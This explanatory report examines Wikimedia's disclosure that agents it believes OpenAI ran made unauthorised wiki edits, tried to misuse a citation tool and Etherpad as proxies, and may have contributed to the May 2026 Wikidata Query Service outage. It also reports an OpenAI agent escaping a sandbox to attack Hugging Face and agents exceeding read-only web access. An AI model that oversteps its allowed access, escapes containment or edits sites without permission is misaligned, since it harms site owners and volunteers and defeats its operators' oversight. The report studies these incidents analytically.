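# OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's platforms: the May 2026 outage, the unauthorised activity and the October 2026 disclosure

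## Wikimedia, AI agents and the statement of 5 October 2026

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation (Wikimedia), the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found activity on its websites by AI agents that it believes were operated by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser. Wikimedia said the agents edited its wikis without the approval that bots need. It said they also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts for the public, and sent heavy automated traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one service. Wikimedia found no evidence that its systems or data were compromised, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

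The partial outage in May 2026 affected the Wikidata Query Service, which lets the public run structured queries on Wikimedia's database of facts, and not Wikipedia. Wikimedia published its findings in October. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which draws on Wikimedia's incident report, the outage lasted from 15:10 UTC on 7 May to 13:50 UTC on 11 May, and at its worst half of all outside requests timed out.

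Accounts differ on the date and the cause. Januschewsky (2026), in *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten*, gives 13 May, the date in the web address of the incident report. Wikimedia's engineers dated the start of the trouble to 7 May in their Phabricator task *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). According to the Reuters story in Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), Wikimedia said that the agents' visits and queries seemed to have triggered the disruption. That is a stronger claim than "may have contributed", which leaves open whether the agents were a large part of the load, a small part or no part at all.

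### Wikimedia and its services

Wikipedia has more than 67 million articles in some 300 languages (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Volunteers write them, and the Wikimedia Foundation, based in California, runs the servers and software. The foundation lives mainly on donations, but it also has some income from companies that pay for access to its content on a commercial scale. Google became a customer in 2022, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity also have deals. These arrangements are contentious. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) describes Wikipedia as a shared resource that a handful of rich firms now mine at industrial scale, turning volunteer labour into proprietary models.

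Volunteer editors write, correct and delete Wikimedia's content, and they decide which bots may edit. Wikipedia permits automated editing if the operator discloses the bot and the community approves it. Paid engineers keep the services running and block traffic that threatens them, and a security team investigates attacks. When unwanted agents cause problems, volunteers are the first to deal with a bad edit and engineers with an overloaded server, while an attempt to misuse a tool may need both. Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, told The Register, as quoted by Novaknown, that volunteers are the ones who "clean up the mess left behind by AI agents".

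Most of this traffic went to parts of Wikimedia that ordinary readers rarely see. Wikidata is a free database of facts (dates, places, people and the links between them) that many Wikipedia pages draw on. People can use the Wikidata Query Service to get, for example, a table of every composer born in Vienna before 1850, with place of death. Researchers, librarians and software developers depend on the service for such queries. Wikimedia Commons holds the photographs, recordings and other media files that the wikis display.

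Programs can reach all this material through Wikimedia's public APIs, which are interfaces that let software request data from a website. A phone app that shows the opening lines of a Wikipedia article would typically fetch them this way. Wikimedia also runs a copy of Etherpad for its community. Etherpad is an open-source tool that lets several people type into the same document at once. It is separate from the encyclopedia, so a note on an Etherpad page doesn't change any Wikipedia article.

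These services are open to strangers by design, so a program can put a great deal of load on them without breaking into anything. Wikimedia found attempts to make Etherpad do something that its host did not intend. It also found millions of page requests, but each was of a kind that Wikimedia invites, and any harm they did came from their number.

### Agents, scrapers and access to the web

An agent works in a loop. Someone gives a language model a written task, and the model produces text that includes a command, such as a search query or the address of a page to open. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next command, and so on until it produces an answer or reaches a limit on time or steps.

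A scraper, also called a crawler, is usually a much simpler program. It only copies pages or data in bulk, working through addresses by fixed rules. Human readers tend to read about the same topics as one another. The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, explained that crawlers "bulk read" large numbers of pages, including unpopular ones. An agent's requests depend on its task and the results of its previous steps. They may also make changes, such as saving an edit or submitting a form.

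The distinction between scrapers and agents is less clear in practice. An agent that can run code can write and run a scraper, and Wikimedia says the agents it found crawled millions of pages. Both appear to a server as a stream of requests. The "aggressive scrapers" that Wikimedia's engineers wrote about in May may or may not be the same software as the "agents" that the foundation wrote about in October. The engineers did not name OpenAI in their record.

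Press coverage used "rogue" for agents that act outside what their operator intended or what a website allows, and Wikimedia adopted the term in quotation marks. It has no technical definition, as Januschewsky points out, and it implies nothing about motive. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that the model in an earlier OpenAI incident was not malicious and had only done what its training optimised it to do. Wikimedia called some of the edits to its wikis "potentially malicious", but this is best read as a judgement about what the edits would have made possible, since nobody outside OpenAI has been able to examine why the agents made them.

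Companies let AI agents use other people's websites partly because many of the tasks customers want done require the web. Developers train agents by having them attempt large numbers of tasks and reinforcing the behaviour that scores well, then test them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring. To practise or be tested on finding information online, an agent needs something to search. Fortune (2026) describes agents in the recent incidents working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa and others sending queries for FBI crime data. A saved copy of a few thousand web pages would be safer, but it could not replace a live database that answers a new query each time.

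Developers therefore try to restrict agents' access. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, described one group of OpenAI's agents as having "(supposedly) controlled access to the Web" for a research benchmark. These agents were supposed to read the public internet without writing to it, but they found wikis they could edit. Security tests are usually stricter, with the agent running in a restricted computer environment that is cut off from the wider internet. In July an OpenAI agent got out of such an environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both failures were publicly known by the time Wikimedia searched its own sites for traces of agent activity.

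### The statement and its origins

Deckelmann wrote the statement, which Wikimedia published on its website on Monday 5 October. She wrote that recent reports had described agents trying to break into websites and online services to use them for unrelated tasks, and that Wikimedia wanted to know whether the same had happened to it. It focused on agents that OpenAI operated. Wikimedia says that it found the activity through its own investigation, and that research from outside groups helped establish whose agents they were. It has not said whether OpenAI warned it beforehand, though it is plausible that OpenAI did not.

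According to the statement, almost all the wiki edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice areas that general readers do not see, and Wikimedia published a list of them. A few edits changed the configuration of a citation tool, apparently to turn it into a proxy, a service that fetches data from another site on someone's behalf. Some agents tried to use Etherpad in the same way, while others wrote notes there about their tasks. The traffic consisted of millions of API requests, millions of crawled pages (mostly from Wikidata and Commons) and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service.

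Deckelmann had found no compromise, but she wrote that Wikimedia was "deeply concerned about the impact of 'rogue' AI agents on platforms like ours". Holt (2026) quoted this line the same day in *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*. Deckelmann was concerned both about what could have happened and about how much effort it took to investigate the activity and trace it to an operator, which a smaller website might not have the staff or money to do. She asked that AI companies, at a minimum, run systems that nonprofit site owners can easily identify and let those owners choose how the systems interact with their services.

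Wikimedia's statement is inconsistent in how firmly it attributes the activity to OpenAI. In one place Wikimedia confirms having "discovered some activity by these 'rogue' OpenAI agents", but in the detailed findings it says only that it believes OpenAI ran them. The second wording is safer to rely on. Wikimedia has published a list of the edits and its engineers' notes on the outage, so both events are matters of record. However, the attribution of the edits to OpenAI's agents is Wikimedia's own conclusion, and it raises only as a possibility that the agents' traffic helped to cause the outage. OpenAI had confirmed neither claim by 12 October, although it had by then admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face and for the activity on a German wiki.

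### Timeline, May to October 2026

Januschewsky discusses the outage alongside the other incidents but does not infer a link. That seems right, although the dates below suggest a connection, because OpenAI itself says its agents' misbehaviour began in May. The outage began four days before these agents' first known attempt to edit the German wikis. They could still have been a source of the traffic, since reading a site does not require the ability to edit it, and Greig mentions research according to which OpenAI's agents scraped the websites of more than 50 organisations over six months earlier in the year.

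- **7 May:** Scrapers begin to overload the Wikidata Query Service, and the partial outage starts.
- **11 May:** Wikimedia's engineers find and block a scraper that their traffic sample had missed, and the outage ends.
- **11 May:** Agents first try to edit a cluster of German-language wikis, according to tbreak.
- **24 May:** The agents make their first successful edit there. More than 15,000 follow on DseWiki, a programming site, mostly after activity rises in June.
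- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous agent, which it dates to earlier that week, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- **21 July:** OpenAI confirms that its own models carried out the attack.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and two independent research firms publish technical reports on the attack, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarises.
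- **4 September:** Researchers make the DseWiki activity public. OpenAI confirms the incident only after Reuters has reported it, according to Fortune (2026).
- **9 September:** Researchers have by now traced the activity to at least 12 further websites.
- **10 September:** Volunteers are still finding new sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).
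- **26 September:** OpenAI has by now notified more than 100 organisations of possible agent activity and has paused training of its latest models.
- **5 October:** Wikimedia publishes Deckelmann's statement.
- **6 October:** Reuters' story carries OpenAI's response: the company appreciates the "detailed findings" and is analysing the activity with Wikimedia.
- **7 October:** OpenAI tells the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) that its investigation, which continues, has not established any effect on Wikimedia's operations in May.
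- **8 October:** Wikimedia Deutschland, the German chapter of the Wikimedia movement, publishes a translation of the statement.
- **12 October:** OpenAI has still not confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Januschewsky.

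## Why automated traffic costs Wikimedia so much

By May 2026 Wikimedia's engineers had been dealing with a surge of automated traffic for more than two years. They attributed most of it to scrapers that collect training data for language models. Any agents that OpenAI ran on the sites added to this already heavy load. How much a bot costs Wikimedia depends on both how many pages it requests and which ones, because the network can deliver a popular page with very little work but has to do much more for an obscure one.

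### How a page reaches a reader

Wikimedia handles about 25 billion page views a month through two main data centres and five caching centres, according to *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, by two of its product managers, Petrillo and Müller. When a reader in Jakarta opens an article, the request goes first to a nearby caching centre. If someone else in the region has opened the article recently, that centre returns a stored (cached) copy at once. If not, the request travels on to a main data centre, where software looks up the page and sends it back, and the caching centre keeps a copy for the next reader. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) explains that the longer trip uses far more of Wikimedia's resources.

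The arrangement suits human readers, who tend to want the same pages at the same time. When the Vatican announced the election of Pope Leo XIV on 8 May 2025, traffic to Wikipedia spiked. Editors constantly update an article during such an event, and each update makes the cached copies out of date, so the core data centre has to supply the page again. But one request to the core can still serve many readers, and Wikimedia built its network to withstand such surges.

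Caching helps much less when a scraper reads in bulk. If ten thousand people read about a new pope in one afternoon, the caches can serve nearly all of them, but when a scraper requests ten thousand articles about minor rivers and village churches, most of those requests go to the core.

Queries to the Wikidata Query Service are even harder to cache, because a stored answer helps only when someone sends exactly the same query again. If a researcher requests a table of composers born in Vienna before 1850 and then changes the year to 1860, the database has to work out the answer from scratch.

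### What Wikimedia measured in 2025

On 1 April 2025, Mueller and her colleagues published two figures that the press has quoted ever since. Both cover all bots, not OpenAI's specifically.

The bandwidth used to download multimedia files from Wikimedia, meaning the amount of data its connections carried for those downloads, had grown by 50% since January 2024. Mueller and colleagues attributed the growth largely to programs that scrape images for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, which then held 144 million files. Petrillo and Müller describe a 50% rise in bandwidth without mentioning that the original measurement covered only media files, which makes the rise sound broader than it was.

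This growth leaves Wikimedia with less spare capacity for sudden surges in human demand. After the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the network could manage. But quite a few people also played an hour-and-a-half-long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's connections to the internet filled up and pages loaded slowly for some users, until engineers rerouted the traffic. Mueller and colleagues argue that the network should have absorbed this human surge easily, but scrapers were already using much of its capacity.

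At least 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic came from bots, although bots made only about 35% of page views overall. Engineers found this after noticing, while migrating some of their systems, that only a fraction of the requests reaching the core data centres came from software that ran the JavaScript code in a page, as a web browser does. This method probably undercounts bots, because a bot that operates a real browser also runs JavaScript and so looks like a person. A person who has switched JavaScript off would be counted as a bot, but few people do that.

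Bots made 35% of page views but 65% of the expensive ones, while people made 65% of page views and 35% of the expensive ones. A bot's page view was therefore roughly 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive (65/35 divided by 35/65). This ratio doesn't measure how much more a bot's page view costs in money, and it assumes that Wikimedia counted page views and expensive requests in comparable ways.

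The 35% figure looks about right. According to the Pew Research Center, bots produced more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia in 2025, and people viewed its articles about 508 million times a day on average over the past decade. That average comes to some 185 billion human views a year, which would put the bots' share in 2025 at roughly 32%. However, any such count depends on telling bots from people, and Wikimedia's detection misses some bots. If bots really made 45% of page views, a bot's request would be about 2.3 times as likely as a person's to be expensive, rather than 3.4 times.

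### How much of this is new?

The most detailed criticism of these figures comes from within the Wikipedia community. In *The "bigg" bosses*, Kolbe, Bri and HaeB (2025) pointed out that Wikimedia had not made clear how much of the burden came from large companies such as OpenAI and how much from smaller start-ups or rogue operators. Bots already made about 27% of page views in December 2020, well before the AI boom, and HaeB, who writes for The Signpost under that name, called the increase to 35% "not exactly dramatic" in the comments below the article. He also argued that even well-behaved crawlers would make up a large share of the expensive traffic because they visit unpopular pages, and that Wikimedia had given no earlier figure to compare with the 65%.

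He is right that the 65% shows no trend by itself. But the rise in bots' share of page views from 27% to 35% is larger than it sounds, because bot views went from about 37 to about 54 for every 100 human ones, an increase of nearly half. The growth in media bandwidth is the better evidence that something changed, because it is measured from a starting point, January 2024.

HaeB also questioned whether the scrapers had an alternative. Wikimedia offers the text of Wikipedia in bulk files, known as dumps, which strain its servers much less than millions of separate requests. But it had not published a dump of the media files on Commons for more than a decade, so anyone who wanted a large, current set of images had to download them piece by piece. Mueller replied that dumps might well help researchers and volunteer developers, but she doubted they would satisfy AI companies, which want tools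 that work on any website. She noted that bots also scrape material Wikimedia already offers as dumps. This suggests that better dumps would reduce the load somewhat but not end it.

Nobody has published a figure for what all this costs. HaeB had seen no attempt to calculate it and suspected that it was a very small part of Wikimedia's budget. That may be true of the servers, but much of the cost is the time engineers spend finding and blocking the traffic. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) lists a target of halving the time Wikimedia's reliability engineers spend fighting scrapers, which suggests that the work takes up a substantial part of their time.

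### From training scrapers to the attacks of January 2026

Search engines and researchers have copied Wikipedia for most of its existence, but Petrillo and Müller say that the volume of crawling and the conduct of some operators have changed. Some bots ignore robots.txt, the file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone, and some get around rate limits, the caps on how many requests a client may make in a given time. Bots have also scraped Wikimedia's bug tracker and code review platform, which hold no encyclopedia articles. Petrillo and Müller add that large companies don't always know how much they take, since several teams in one company may collect the same data separately.

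Bots also disguise themselves. Every program sends a label with its requests, the user-agent string, but the label can be false. According to Kolbe and colleagues, Giuseppe Lavagetto, a Wikimedia engineer, said in a 2025 presentation that most of the traffic labelled as the crawlers of ChatGPT, Claude or Meta came from cloud providers of all sizes and not from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's name on a request is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI sent it. Other bots have no honest label and can be counted as human readers.

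Disguised bots make it harder to know how many people still read Wikipedia. In October 2025 Wikimedia reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that visits fell by 23%, or more than 1.1 billion a month, between 2022 and 2025. This figure covers a longer period, so it does not contradict Wikimedia's. A writer for The Signpost, who reported the Similarweb estimate in January 2026, suspected that the human audience was even smaller than Wikimedia's filtered data suggested, because some bots always evade the filters. The writer doubted that AI summaries were the main cause of the decline and thought a generational change more likely.

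In January 2026 scrapers overwhelmed the Wikidata Query Service, according to the engineers' discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, their bug tracker, titled *Find a solution for SPARQL federation that is blocked*. One attack began at about 10:00 UTC, and at its height most queries failed. Two hours later the engineers began blocking bot traffic. The service recovered, but the number of queries fell so sharply that they realised they were also blocking legitimate users, and they relaxed the rule at about 14:10.

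When the scrapers came back, the engineers restored the stricter block, and this time it also blocked a small program that sent two requests an hour. Its owner reported that it had been failing for four hours, with an error message about respecting Wikimedia's policy on robots. The engineer who had applied the block apologised and said he had acted hastily because the service was "completely down". He loosened the rules, found that they were still too strict, and loosened them again. He blamed "AI scrapers" without naming a company, so nothing in this record connects the January attacks with OpenAI.

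Other blocks have had similar side effects, which bandwidth figures do not measure. Lavagetto had told other website owners that Wikimedia's method of stopping crawlers did not disrupt real users. Later, a long-standing Wikipedia editor found that images and map links no longer worked, and Lavagetto acknowledged that one of his team's filters was probably the cause. He said the filter had been the only way at the time to keep images available to much of Asia and the Americas.

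The pressure continued into the spring. Stanford HAI's *Wikipedia in the Age of AI and Bots* (2026), which announced a February talk by Petrillo, attributes an increase in incidents to changes in traffic that came with the growth of language models. In April the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reported "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" in its draft annual plan but gave no number. The most recent total is therefore still Pew's figure of 88 billion views in 2025, which covers all bots on Wikipedia.

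### What agents add

The traffic that Wikimedia attributes to OpenAI's agents is small compared with that total. Bots made about 10 million views of Wikipedia in an average hour of 2025. Wikimedia says the agents crawled "millions" of pages, which may be no more than about an hour of ordinary bot traffic. The comparison is rough, because the agents mostly crawled Wikidata and Commons, which Pew's figure excludes, and because Wikimedia has not said how long the crawling lasted. Still, page crawling by these agents is unlikely to have raised Wikimedia's overall costs much.

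Caching does little to reduce the load from the hundreds of thousands of queries. An agent writes its queries for the task at hand, and if one fails or returns too much, it may try several variations, each new to the database. A badly written query can also occupy a server for much longer than a page request does. The query service is much smaller than the network that delivers Wikipedia, so a volume of traffic that would go unnoticed elsewhere may have contributed to the partial outage in May.

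Agents' edits create work that scraping does not, since volunteers must check each one and perhaps undo it. Wikimedia warned in its October statement, as Greig reported, that agents might make misleading edits on a large scale or find and exploit security flaws. When an agent tries to use a citation tool or a notepad as a proxy, engineers have to find out what it attempted, whether it succeeded and who was running it. A handful of such requests puts almost no load on the servers but may take up days of staff time. Deckelmann told The Register that the pressure on Wikimedia's infrastructure "adds costs for servers and humans", according to Novaknown. With agents, the human costs are likely to be larger than the server costs.

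### Why fewer human visits matter

Most of Wikipedia's donors and editors come from its readers, who see donation appeals and an edit button on its pages. People who get the same facts from a chatbot or a summary above the search results see neither.

The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that about 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month, 7.7 million donate and 273,000 edit. That is about one donor for every 200 readers and one editor for every 5,500. These ratios are approximate, because the Foundation counts devices as a stand-in for readers and its donor figure dates from the 2023–24 financial year. If donors and editors fell in proportion to the 8% drop in page views, Wikimedia would lose about 600,000 donors and 22,000 editors. The real loss is probably smaller, at least at first, because the visits most easily lost are from people who look up a single fact and leave, and who seldom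 donate or edit. The loss could grow over time, because regular readers and editors often start out as casual readers.

Nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google Search, and Wikimedia believes this traffic is in lasting decline. One target Datta lists is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December.

Wikimedia faces rising costs from bots while it loses some of the readers whose donations pay for the servers. Khattar and Kostakis argue that donors have unknowingly ended up subsidising the training of commercial AI models, and that scrapers have become Wikipedia's heaviest users. Wikimedia's figures show that scrapers account for most of the expensive traffic, though people still make most of the page views. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in December 2025 that people do not give money to Wikipedia in order to subsidise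 OpenAI. Wikimedia had not then published any estimate of what OpenAI was costing it.

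## The May 2026 outage of the Wikidata Query Service

The Wikidata Query Service worked badly for almost four days in May because scrapers sent it more work than its database could handle. Wikimedia's engineers established this at the time, but it is far less certain whether OpenAI's agents were among those scrapers. The answer depends partly on how the service works, since a few hundred thousand queries can be a trivial load or a very heavy one.

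### How the service answers a query

Wikidata stores facts as short statements, each of which links an item to a value through a named property. For example, a statement might link a composer to Vienna through the property "place of birth". Together the statements form a graph, a network of items with labelled links. Wikidata had over 117 million items in May 2025, according to Patel-Schneider's *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries*.

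Users write their queries in SPARQL, a standard language for searching such graphs. A query describes a pattern with gaps, and a database program called Blazegraph looks for every combination of items that fits. To list composers born in Vienna before 1850, Blazegraph might find everyone born in Vienna, then discard those who were not composers or were born too late. It could also start from everyone in Wikidata born before 1850, but it would have to examine many more statements to produce the same list. Two queries that look alike can therefore require very different amounts of work.

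Each server holds its own copy of the graph, which separate software keeps up to date with the constant edits to Wikidata. Wikitech's *Wikidata Platform* lists several components, including a "streaming producer", which turns edits into a stream of changes, and a "streaming consumer", which applies those changes to the copy on a server. Engineers call the delay between an edit and its arrival in the query service "lag". The consumer writes to the same Blazegraph database that answers the public's queries, so an overloaded database can fall behind on both updates and queries.

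Lag also affects people who never use the query service. When it stays above ten minutes for a sustained period, Wikidata slows down the bots that edit it, as an engineer explained in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error*. This gives the servers time to catch up, but it also means that heavy use of the query service can delay people who add facts to Wikidata.

### Why running time matters as much as the number of queries

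By Little's law, the average number of queries in progress equals the number that arrive per second multiplied by the number of seconds each one takes. If ten queries arrive every second and each takes 30 seconds, an average of 300 are in progress at once. If 200 simple lookups arrive every second and each takes 0.05 seconds, the average is only 10, a thirtieth as many, even though lookups arrive at twenty times the rate.

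The service abandons a query after about a minute. On Wikimedia Phabricator, an engineer advised analysts looking for timed-out queries to check for those that ended in a server error after more than 60 seconds. A query that times out has used a minute of the database's time and returned nothing, and the program that sent it may try again.

Overload can also make itself worse. Queries compete for the same processors and memory, so each one takes longer when many are running, which increases the number in progress. If the 200 lookups a second slowed from 0.05 seconds to 0.5 seconds each, 100 would be in progress instead of 10, even though they were arriving at the same rate. A modest amount of extra traffic can therefore seriously disrupt a service that is already close to its limit, but might go unnoticed on a quiet day.

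### An ageing database

The query service was close to its limit well before May. In *New Database Back End for WDQS*, a proposal to replace the service's Blazegraph database, Wikimedia's staff reported about one incident a week serious enough to affect the service's reliability targets. They also reported that the speed of answers and the number of queries the service could process varied erratically. Blazegraph's developers abandoned it in 2018, according to Novaknown. In April 2025 a Wikimedia engineer wrote that the database had become increasingly unstable as it grew, and that repairing an earlier case of data corruption had taken about 60 days.

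Some databases are faster than Blazegraph. Patel-Schneider ran four open-source databases through three existing benchmarks and a new one, all made up of Wikidata queries. QLever was the fastest, and Blazegraph was significantly slower than some of the others. Wikimedia's staff chose QLever after testing it on rented cloud servers and on their own hardware, but they measured its speed on a limited set of queries, some of which they had rewritten. Patel-Schneider found that all four databases depart from the SPARQL standard in places, so some users may have to rewrite their queries too.

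The Signpost reported in February 2026 that Wikimedia planned to complete the move by summer 2027. The article attributed Wikidata's difficulties more to relationships between people than to technology, and called for better ways for the community to discuss such problems. These difficulties may explain why the replacement took so long to arrange. In May 2026, the service still ran on a database that nobody had maintained for years.

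Two earlier incidents resemble parts of the May outage. On 10 November 2025, lag rose sharply in Wikimedia's Dallas data centre for about 20 minutes, and later in both Dallas and Virginia for more than two hours. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) records that engineers saw no blatantly abusive traffic in their usual tools, so they began searching Blazegraph's own log. From 25 March 2026, operators of editing bots encountered persistently high lag, mostly on one server. One of them reported on 3 April that every request from such a bot was failing.

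### The course of the outage

The problems began at 15:10 UTC on Thursday 7 May, according to Novaknown's account of the engineers' post-incident report. By 17:00, lag was above Wikimedia's target across the whole Virginia data centre, while Dallas was unaffected, according to the engineers' task on Wikimedia Phabricator.

They later identified two faults. Blazegraph was so overloaded that many users' queries timed out. Wikimedia's own code for throttling clients that made excessive demands on the database also throttled the streaming consumer, so the database rejected Wikimedia's own updates with a "too many requests" error. The growing lag triggered the protection on Wikidata itself, and wikidata.org began to throttle requests.

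On Friday morning the engineers reviewed their alerts and took the main group of query servers in Virginia out of service so that the updates could get through. They brought the servers back 66 minutes later, at 10:51 UTC, but lag soon started to rise again. The engineers also set rate limits on clients that were querying aggressively and timing out. Fewer queries then timed out, but the outage continued through the weekend.

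One engineer had prepared a small change that would have let the consumer's updates through, but he did not want to deploy it just before a weekend without thinking through its effects on other parts of the system. He expected the team to apply limits by hand and restart Blazegraph when necessary. His caution seems reasonable, because the change would have kept the data fresher but would not have removed the scrapers, and a mistake in it could have made the outage worse.

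On Monday 11 May the engineers found and blocked a scraper they had previously missed. Timeouts returned to their usual rate, and the servers caught up on the backlog of edits. Novaknown gives 13:50 UTC as the end of the outage, which makes it about 94 hours and 40 minutes long.

The engineers' task independently supports the main points of this account, including the start on 7 May, the weekend of disruption and the recovery on 11 May. The exact times come from Novaknown, which also reports that, at the peak, half of all outside requests timed out and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old. If the timeout figure came from the engineers' chart of failures, it could include some requests that the rate limits had turned away. Engineers had pointed out in January, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *wdqs*, a task about alerts for failed queries, that the chart mixed server errors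 with requests the service had refused.

13 May, the date Januschewsky gives for the outage and the one in the postmortem's URL, is probably the day engineers created the page. In their task on 11 May, after the alerts had been resolved, they promised to publish an incident report "this week", and 13 May was the Wednesday of that week. By 13 May the service had been working normally for two days.

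### Why the sample missed a scraper

The engineers used a sample of one in every 128 requests to all of Wikimedia's sites to decide which clients to limit on Friday. Sampling keeps the data small enough to explore quickly and works well for finding a client that sends a very large number of requests, since a client that sends a million will appear in the sample nearly 8,000 times.

The method is much worse at finding clients that send few requests. Each request has a 127 in 128 chance of being left out, so a client that makes 100 requests has a 46% chance, or (127/128)^100, of being missed entirely. If each of those requests ran for a minute, the client would have used 100 minutes of the database's time.

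A single client sending only 100 requests could not have kept the service down for four days, but a scraper can spread its queries over many internet addresses, each of which may look like a separate client. If it sent 100 queries from each of 1,000 addresses, the sample would contain about 780 of the 100,000 queries, but 46% of the addresses would not appear in it and another 36% would appear just once. An engineer looking for the busiest addresses would see nothing unusual. This is only one possible explanation, because the engineers wrote that the sample had not captured the scraper but did not record how many requests it had sent or from how many addresses.

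A count of requests gives a fast lookup and a minute-long search the same weight, so even a complete count can mislead. The engineers found the scraper in the query service's own logs, using both the stored copies and the live records on the servers. They wrote a rule to block it based on its "signatures", the features its requests had in common.

The November incident had exposed much the same blind spot, but the engineers had checked the database log within hours then. In May they did not identify the scraper from the logs until the fourth day after the trouble began. Friday's limits had some effect, which may have made the sample seem adequate, and a weekend followed. Afterwards the engineers decided to add instructions for examining the logs in real time to their runbooks (written incident procedures).

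The rate limits also affected legitimate users, according to Novaknown, and Wikimedia later lifted the limits. Nobody has published the number of people affected. A researcher whose queries had been timing out could then have had them refused, and could not easily have told the two problems apart. Other users received results that looked normal but left out the previous day's edits. The missing edits may matter little for historical data, but an editor using the service to find mistakes could have seen ones that someone had just corrected.

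### Did OpenAI's agents contribute?

In the postmortem, Wikimedia's engineers attributed the outage to "aggressive web scrapers" but did not say who ran them. Wikimedia first named OpenAI in its October statement. Novaknown points out that Wikimedia has not said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that the sample missed.

OpenAI has neither accepted nor flatly denied a part in the outage. Its statement of 6 October, in Business Standard, did not address the cause, and a day later it told RIA Novosti only that its continuing investigation had not established any effect. Januschewsky cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI had so far been unable to verify that its bots contributed. These replies are compatible with Wikimedia's position, since OpenAI may have failed to establish an effect either because there was none or because it had not finished looking. It had a lot of records to review,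 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) according to Bot Mutiny.

Wikimedia's figure of "hundreds of thousands" of queries allows a rough estimate of how much the agents could have contributed to the outage. If they sent 300,000 queries, all during the outage and at a steady pace, the rate would have been about 0.9 a second. The table shows the average number of queries that would have been in progress for different running times, and how that number changes if the agents sent the same total in a single day or over six months.

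| Time each query takes | All in one day (3.5 a second) | Over the whole outage (0.9 a second) | Over six months (0.02 a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 30 seconds | 104 | 26 | 0.6 |
| 60 seconds | 208 | 53 | 1.1 |

The possible results differ by a factor of about 200,000. If the agents mostly sent simple lookups, they would have had almost no effect on the service at any of these rates. If they sent long searches in a short burst, they could have been a serious burden. If they spread their queries over six months, only about 6,500 would have fallen within the outage, and even slow ones would have added little load. Wikimedia has published neither the running times nor the dates of the agents' queries. The engineers' task does not give the service's normal load either, so the share of the total that 0.9 queries a second would represent is unknown.

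The recovery on 11 May is more informative. Timeouts returned to their usual rate once the engineers had blocked the missing scraper, presumably with Friday's limits still in place. If OpenAI's agents were a large part of the problem, they were probably either that scraper or among the clients the engineers had already limited. The service recovered despite any agents that escaped both measures and kept sending queries, so their load cannot have been decisive. Agents that escaped both measures could still have been a large part of the problem if they happened to stop at about the same time.

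Some of the missing scraper's behaviour would fit an AI agent. It barely showed up, if at all, in a count of requests but caused many timeouts, which suggests slow queries, many addresses or both. An agent that writes its own queries by trial and error can easily produce slow ones, but so can a badly designed research script or a conventional scraper. The engineers managed to block the traffic by its shared features, but that doesn't show what kind of software sent it.

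The timing is also weak evidence. If the service had about one significant incident a week, any operator whose agents used it for several months would almost certainly have been active during one. Scrapers had also brought the service down in January, and nothing connects OpenAI with those attacks. The May outage was unusually long, but the missed scraper and the weekend explain much of its length without any unusual source of traffic.

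Wikimedia's "may have contributed" is about as strong a claim as this evidence justifies. The agents used the service heavily, if Wikimedia has identified them correctly, and the service was fragile enough for a moderate number of slow queries to matter. But nobody has publicly shown that any of the agents' queries ran during those 94 hours.

### Which logs would settle the matter

Wikimedia logs queries to the service in the table `event.wdqs_external_sparql_query`, which records how long each raw query ran and whether it ended in an error. Analysts could select the queries that Wikimedia attributes to OpenAI's agents, keep those sent between 15:10 UTC on 7 May and 13:50 UTC on 11 May, and add up their running times. Dividing the sum by the total for all clients would give the agents' share of the load. Wikimedia evidently still has some record of the agents' queries, since it was able to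 count them, but it has not said whether the detailed logs from May survive in full.

Running times recorded during the outage can be misleading, because a query that normally finishes in a second may have taken a minute on an overloaded server. Adding up the times would then count some queries that were merely slowed by the congestion as causes of it. Analysts could correct for this by rerunning a sample of the agents' queries and a sample of other clients' queries on an idle server and comparing the times.

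A simpler check would be to compare the agents' requests with the rule engineers used to block the scraper on 11 May. If the requests match the rule, OpenAI's agents were very probably the missing scraper or part of it. If they don't, the agents could still have been among the clients the engineers limited on Friday, and comparing the requests with Friday's rules would test that.

OpenAI could help answer the question with any records it has of the commands its agents issued. These should include the text and time of each query, and Wikimedia could look for the same queries in its own logs. A match would also confirm whose agents they were, which Wikimedia otherwise has to infer from indirect evidence. OpenAI has said that it is analysing the activity with Wikimedia, so they may already be making this comparison, but neither has published a result.

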